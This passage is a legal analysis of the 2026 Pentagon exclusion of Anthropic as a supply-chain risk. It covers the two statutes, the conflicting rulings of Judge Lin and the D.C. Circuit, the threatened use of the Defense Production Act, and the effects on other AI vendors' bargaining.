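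Ending a contract also does little to remove a supplier whose products reach the Pentagon through another company. Most military users reached Claude through Palantir, so the Pentagon could have cancelled its own agreement with Anthropic and still had Claude on its networks. To remove such a supplier from all covered government systems at once, officials can issue a supply-chain exclusion, an order that bars its products on national-security grounds.

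### The directives of 27 February 2026

At 3:47 p.m., before the 5 p.m. deadline Hegseth had given Anthropic, President Trump ordered every federal agency in a social media post to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology". He gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out, and threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time.

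Hegseth posted his own directive a little over an hour later. He told the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk and declared that no company doing business with the military "may conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a firm that sold boots to the Army from using Claude to answer customers' emails.

The formal paperwork came afterwards. Michael signed his four-page risk memo on 2 March, and Hegseth made the official determination the next day. He designated Anthropic under two statutes, and the company received notice on 4 March. On 5 March the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products from all systems and networks within 180 days, and to write the prohibition into current and future contracts with defense companies.

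Civilian agencies moved faster, and by the end of that week the Treasury had removed Anthropic's models and the agency that maintains nuclear warheads had issued stop-work orders. More than a hundred businesses also contacted Anthropic about the risks of dealing with it, and one partner with a multi-million-dollar annual contract replaced Claude with a competitor's model in its work for the Food and Drug Administration.

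### Two statutes on supply-chain risk

Congress passed the older statute, 10 U.S.C. 3252, because it feared that a globalised technology industry had exposed military systems to attack. In its 2012 instructions, the Pentagon described the danger as sabotage or subversion by "foreign intelligence, terrorists, or other hostile elements". The newer statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The two statutes define risk similarly, but a few differences in wording turned out to matter a great deal.

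| | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| **Who may pose the risk** | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| **What that party may do** | Sabotage a system, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, or "otherwise subvert" it | Sabotage a product, maliciously introduce an unwanted function, extract data, or "otherwise manipulate" it |
| **To what end** | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise degrade" the system's function | To surveil, deny, disrupt or "otherwise manipulate" the product's function |
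| **Written findings** | Exclusion is necessary to protect national security, and less intrusive measures are not reasonably available | The same |
| **Main procedural safeguard** | Consult officials, and tell Congress which less intrusive measures the Pentagon considered | Give the supplier notice and a chance to respond, beforehand unless the matter is urgent |
| **Reach** | National security systems, such as those for intelligence, command and weapons | Covered information technology, including subcontracts that use the supplier for the agency's work |
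| **Reviewing court** | A federal district court | Only the D.C. Circuit, on a petition filed within 60 days |

Under either statute, the Pentagon can exclude a subcontractor as well as a company it pays directly. Neither statute lets it stop contractors from doing unrelated private business with an excluded company.

Because of the split in reviewing courts, Anthropic sued twice on 9 March, in California and in Washington.

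### The California ruling

Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California blocked both directives and the section 3252 designation on 26 March, then ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She easily struck down Hegseth's ban on all commercial activity with the company because the government conceded that no statute supported it, but the designation required more argument.

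Lin read "adversary" and "subvert" as referring to covert acts and hacks, whereas Anthropic had stated its prohibitions openly. The government argued that a company hostile enough to criticise the Pentagon in the press might turn to sabotage if it lost the negotiation, but Lin found nothing in the record to support this. Since the government no longer claimed that Claude itself was unusually risky, its case depended on whether it could trust Anthropic. Lin reasoned that if distrust were enough, the secretary could exclude any supplier that seemed arrogant or difficult, and the statute's limits would have no effect.

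The Pentagon also had to find that nothing less intrusive would work. Hegseth said so in writing, but there is no discussion of alternatives in the record or in his six identical letters to congressional committees. Lin thought ordinary procurement powers would have been enough. The Pentagon replied that those powers would not address Anthropic's role as a subcontractor, a stronger argument than Lin acknowledged. Lin answered that contractors generally may not give subcontracts above $45,000 to a company the government has debarred, but that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, and Anthropic had not been debarred. Still, the Pentagon could have told Palantir to use another model, and Michael never mentioned the subcontractor problem in his memo.

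Regulations also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael, who was negotiating the contract with Anthropic, wrote it instead. He said a reorganisation had given his office this work, but the regulations had not changed.

Lin also doubted that the Pentagon believed its own reasons. On the morning of 4 March, two days after calling Anthropic an unacceptable threat, Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here." In April the White House discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it. The government's explanation also changed. Michael first warned the court that Anthropic might shut Claude off during an operation, but a week later he wrote only about the danger of poisoned updates.

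The Fifth Amendment normally entitles a company to notice and a chance to reply before the government labels it a security risk and bars it from federal work. Lin relied on a D.C. Circuit decision from nine days earlier, in a case where the Chinese sensor maker Hesai challenged its place on a list of Chinese military companies. Anthropic learned the factual basis for its designation only after it sued. Earlier notice might have made a difference, because Michael's main fear came from a misunderstanding of how Claude works on military networks, which Anthropic could have corrected.

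The government argued that the dispute was about a contract term, not speech. Judge Lin pointed to officials' writing at the time, in which Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" among the reasons its risk had grown. The government also told the court that it feared secret changes to the model whatever the contract said. Lin took this as a concession that Anthropic would have been punished even if it had accepted the Pentagon's terms, and concluded that the government had retaliated against protected speech.

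Anthropic lost one claim because it did not persuade Lin that the president had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using a product. The court still considered the agencies' actions in carrying out his order unlawful because the order punished speech.

The ruling set aside the section 3252 designation and allowed an injunction against the directives. It left the Pentagon free to end its contracts with Anthropic lawfully, choose other vendors, and refuse to buy any model with a usage restriction.

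### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

The exclusion under section 4713 had stayed in force throughout. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend it while the case continued. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, the judges weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against court supervision of military AI supply during a war. Blanche called the order "a resounding victory for military readiness" in a post reported in Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*.

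The Pentagon reaffirmed its decision on 3 June, and Anthropic filed a second petition in case the first no longer covered the decision (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*). The court rejected both petitions on 25 September by two votes to one.

#### Why "manipulate" needed no bad motive

Anthropic argued that section 4713 required a supplier to intend harm, because Congress had written it for hostile states and other bad actors. Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, disagreed. As CCIA recounts, the majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", and took "manipulate" to mean "to skillfully arrange, operate, or control" and "deny" to mean "to decline to grant or allow".

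Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse requests to choose targets without human review. On the majority's reading, the developer has manipulated the product by designing it to decline a function the Pentagon wants, even if the developer announced the refusal in advance and had good motives.

Some facts supported the D.C. Circuit's position. Anthropic builds refusals into Claude and also trains it on a "constitution", a set of principles that include respect for privacy and political freedom, so the Pentagon had no complete list of what Claude would decline. In the majority's view, the Anthropic executive's comment about a military operation had also left officials unsure whether Claude would perform as needed. Lin gave the same incident little weight.

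The statute's wording supports arguments on both sides. Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item in the list, the introduction of unwanted functions, which suggests that it did not require malice for the others. It also wrote "any person" where the older statute has "an adversary". But "otherwise manipulate" comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and courts often use the specific terms in a list to interpret a general phrase that follows them. Frazier (2026) argued in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc* that the majority had relied on a dictionary when Congress's own statements about the threat supported the opposite reading.

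#### Judge Henderson's dissent

Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson concluded that Anthropic's conduct was not a supply-chain risk and that the Pentagon therefore had no authority under the statute to exclude the company. At the May hearing, she had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach" (Whitford, 2026, *US panel weighs if Anthropic risk finding within bounds or ‘spectacular overreach’*).

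In dissent, Henderson used the same tools of interpretation as the majority, along with the law's legislative history. As quoted by CCIA, Henderson described the law's targets as "nefarious actors" and their conduct as "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Henderson also warned that under the majority's definition, a contractor willing and able to enforce a restriction the Pentagon considers unreasonable becomes "not only a risk but a certainty".

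That warning is hard to answer from the definition alone. Every leading developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so on the majority's reading they all manipulate their products. The remaining protection is the two written findings, that exclusion is necessary and that no milder measure is reasonably available. Both involve judgments about national security, on which the majority said the Pentagon deserved "more deference".

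#### Process and speech

Section 4713 allows an agency head to postpone notice if an urgent national-security interest requires immediate action, and the Pentagon did so. The majority held that the Pentagon satisfied due process because it then promptly told Anthropic about the exclusion and the reasons for it, and gave the company a fair opportunity to contest them. The six-month transition seems inconsistent with the claim of urgency. The Pentagon could answer that it had to stop depending on Claude at once but could not safely remove it in a day.

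The majority accepted that the First Amendment protects Anthropic's advocacy and that the exclusion seriously harmed the company, but it rejected the claim that the advocacy caused the exclusion. Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026) reproduces the timeline behind that conclusion. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety since its founding, yet the Pentagon gave it a contract in July 2025 and kept negotiating after Amodei published a long essay in January 2026 on limits for AI weapons. The Pentagon acted only when the company refused the "all lawful uses" term. Hegseth's insults, the court wrote, seldom offer "a sound basis for judging the lawfulness of federal executive action", and his post was in any case about the refusal. Henderson did not reach this question.

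The timeline is good evidence that Anthropic's earlier advocacy did not cause the exclusion. It is weaker evidence about the last few days, because Amodei refused the term and criticised the Pentagon's position in the same public statement. Hegseth had threatened the designation on 24 February, before that statement, which supports the majority's view. But press coverage of the dispute had begun by then, and Michael explicitly complained about the press in his memo, the only analysis behind the designation. There was no private refusal that would have let us separate the effect of the refusal from that of the public criticism.

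### How both rulings can stand

The courts interpreted different statutes, so their readings of "supply-chain risk" did not contradict each other. A company can "manipulate" a product without being an adversary who "subverts" it. On process, section 4713 expressly allows late notice to the supplier in urgent cases. Lin was also considering the president's order and Hegseth's ban on commercial activity, neither of which section 4713 could have authorised.

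The courts do disagree about the role of Anthropic's speech. Judge Lin found that the company's criticism was a substantial reason for the government's actions, while the D.C. Circuit found no causal connection based on largely the same events. Neither court binds the other, so both findings stand, each for the designation that court reviewed.

The Pentagon therefore still has what it wanted most. Contractors may not use Claude in their work for the Pentagon, but they may use it elsewhere, and civilian agencies may buy it. A shipbuilder could use Claude to market ferries but not to write software for a submarine. It would need to know which employees and suppliers use Claude on which jobs, so some companies may find it easier to stop using Claude altogether. Lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider dropping it, according to Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't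 Contractors*.

Neither case is necessarily over. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear its case there (a rehearing en banc), and that case was still open in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably take it, because it had overturned panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Three cases are weak evidence for a forecast, though Henderson's dissent gives the other judges an argument they could use. If the court agreed to rehear the case, it would ordinarily vacate the panel's judgment, but the exclusion would stay in force unless the judges also suspended it.

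In the California case, the government appealed Lin's March injunction to the Ninth Circuit on 2 April. Both sides then asked that court to wait for the D.C. Circuit's decision. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal the August ruling too. The Ninth Circuit would not have to follow the D.C. Circuit's decision on free speech, but the government would certainly cite that decision.

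### The threat to use the Defense Production Act

On 24 February, Hegseth threatened to use emergency production powers under the Defense Production Act, which would have meant declaring Anthropic essential to national security. He excluded the company instead, so no court has decided whether the act would have let him remove Anthropic's restrictions.

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, during the Korean War, and renews most of it for limited periods. Its best-known power is the priority order, which lets the government require a company to accept an order for national defense and fill it before other customers' orders. Wilfully disobeying is a crime, and the act protects companies that comply from claims by customers whose orders were delayed as a result. The act also allows the government to allocate materials, services and facilities, a broader power that it uses much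 less often.

The Pentagon routinely attaches priority ratings to orders for parts and equipment, and AI services are not obviously different. If computing capacity were short, the Pentagon could probably order 10,000 Claude Gov accounts and require Anthropic to serve them before its commercial customers. That would give the military faster access to a product Anthropic already sells, but on Anthropic's existing terms, which Hegseth wanted to change.

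**Could an order remove a usage restriction?** The Pentagon argues that the act lets it require a company to perform "contracts", and that a contract includes its terms. A power to compel a sale would be of little use if the seller could attach any condition. But under the Commerce Department's rules for priority orders, a supplier may generally reject an order if the buyer will not meet the supplier's regularly established terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its two prohibitions are such terms, since it has included them in every version of the policy for Pentagon work.

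The Pentagon might respond that this exception is about ordinary commercial matters like price and payment, and that Anthropic negotiates its government policy with each customer. The Commerce Department can also direct a supplier to accept an order it could otherwise reject. The vendor has the better reading of the current rule, but the government would have a respectable case, particularly in wartime.

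The Pentagon has a weaker case for an order that would require retraining. Under the same rules, a supplier may generally turn down an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform. Anthropic does not sell a version of Claude trained to carry out autonomous strikes. The Pentagon could point to Claude Gov as proof that Anthropic performs custom training as a service. That argument is convincing for modest adjustments, such as teaching the model to handle another kind of classified document, but much less so for an ability that Anthropic says it has never tested.

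Retraining might also raise a constitutional problem. In *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make*, Özden (2026) argued that Anthropic would have had to create new Claude models willing to take part in surveillance and autonomous warfare, and that the Constitution protects it from such coercion. Özden relied on *303 Creative LLC v. Elenis*, the 2023 case in which the Supreme Court held that Colorado could not force a web designer to create wedding sites with messages the designer rejected. The argument depends on treating a model's training as the developer's own expression, which is far from settled. It also fits the dispute imperfectly, because the two prohibitions were only contract terms and Anthropic could have deleted them without changing the model. The argument would matter more if the Pentagon dropped the terms and Claude still refused.

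A retraining order would also be hard to enforce. A developer forced to train a model against its will has a strong incentive to do the minimum, and nobody can inspect a model as completely as a valve, which an inspector can measure and reject if it is the wrong size. Michael's main fear was of a hostile company building a black box for the military, and a retraining order would come close to creating one. The Pentagon would probably do better to fine-tune a copy itself or pay a willing competitor.

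Lin saw the threat as evidence of pretext, because a company cannot easily be both essential to national security and a danger to it. The Pentagon can reply that if the military badly needs a tool but does not trust the conditions attached to it, it may reasonably want either to control the tool or to get rid of it. But that is an objection to Anthropic's conditions, and it does not support the claim that the company was likely to sabotage its own product.

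### What exclusion does to other vendors' bargaining

A vendor that risks losing only a contract can weigh the contract's value against the value of its safety limits. But Anthropic estimated that the government's actions together would reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", far more than the value of its $200 million agreement. Few companies would accept a loss of that size to keep limits in a usage policy.

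Anthropic made the estimate itself, assuming it could do no business with defense contractors or federal agencies. Since the August ruling, only the narrower exclusion under section 4713 remains, and it should cost the company much less. The government cited Anthropic's revenue growth in the spring as a sign that the designation had done little harm. Lin replied that the injunction was protecting the company by then, which is fair, although the D.C. Circuit's exclusion was in force during the same months.

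The evidence of harm in the first weeks is solid. Worried customers contacted the company, and at least one partner switched. Lin also cited a brief in which trade associations for government contractors described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". The groups had an interest in the outcome, but they were reporting what their members said was already happening. Much of that disruption probably came from Hegseth's unlawful ban on all commercial dealings, which left companies unsure what they were allowed to do.

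The briefs are less reliable about the future. The same associations, which also filed a brief supporting Anthropic in Washington (Industry Trade Associations, 2026), feared that their members could face similar treatment without any findings or process. A group of 38 AI employees predicted that professionals would stop openly debating the risks of their technology. Both outcomes are plausible, but neither brief could show that they had happened. After the September ruling, Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech* suggested that contractors might be more careful about publicising disputes with the Pentagon.

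Keeping a dispute private would protect vendors less than they might hope. According to the D.C. Circuit, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a term the Pentagon considered essential, so a vendor that refused such a term privately could also be excluded. A quiet vendor would avoid provoking officials, but it would also give up the public support that helped OpenAI rewrite its surveillance terms in March.

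OpenAI's amendment is some evidence against the bleakest predictions, because the Pentagon agreed to more explicit language on purchased data in the same week as Anthropic's designation. However, OpenAI had already accepted "all lawful purposes", so its experience shows that a vendor can still negotiate details after conceding the main point. The eight suppliers that agreed to "lawful operational use" by May may have done so out of fear, because they wanted the business, or because they never objected to the term. No published evidence shows which of these motives applied.

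The Pentagon has a stronger case for refusing to buy from a vendor than for excluding it. Its supporters can defend a refusal to buy by saying that a buyer responsible for a war needs suppliers who accept its essential terms. But exclusion also stops other companies from using the product in their own work for the military, even where the disputed restriction would never apply. An engineering firm that used Claude to check the wiring plans for a barracks has to find another model, even though it had no use for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance.
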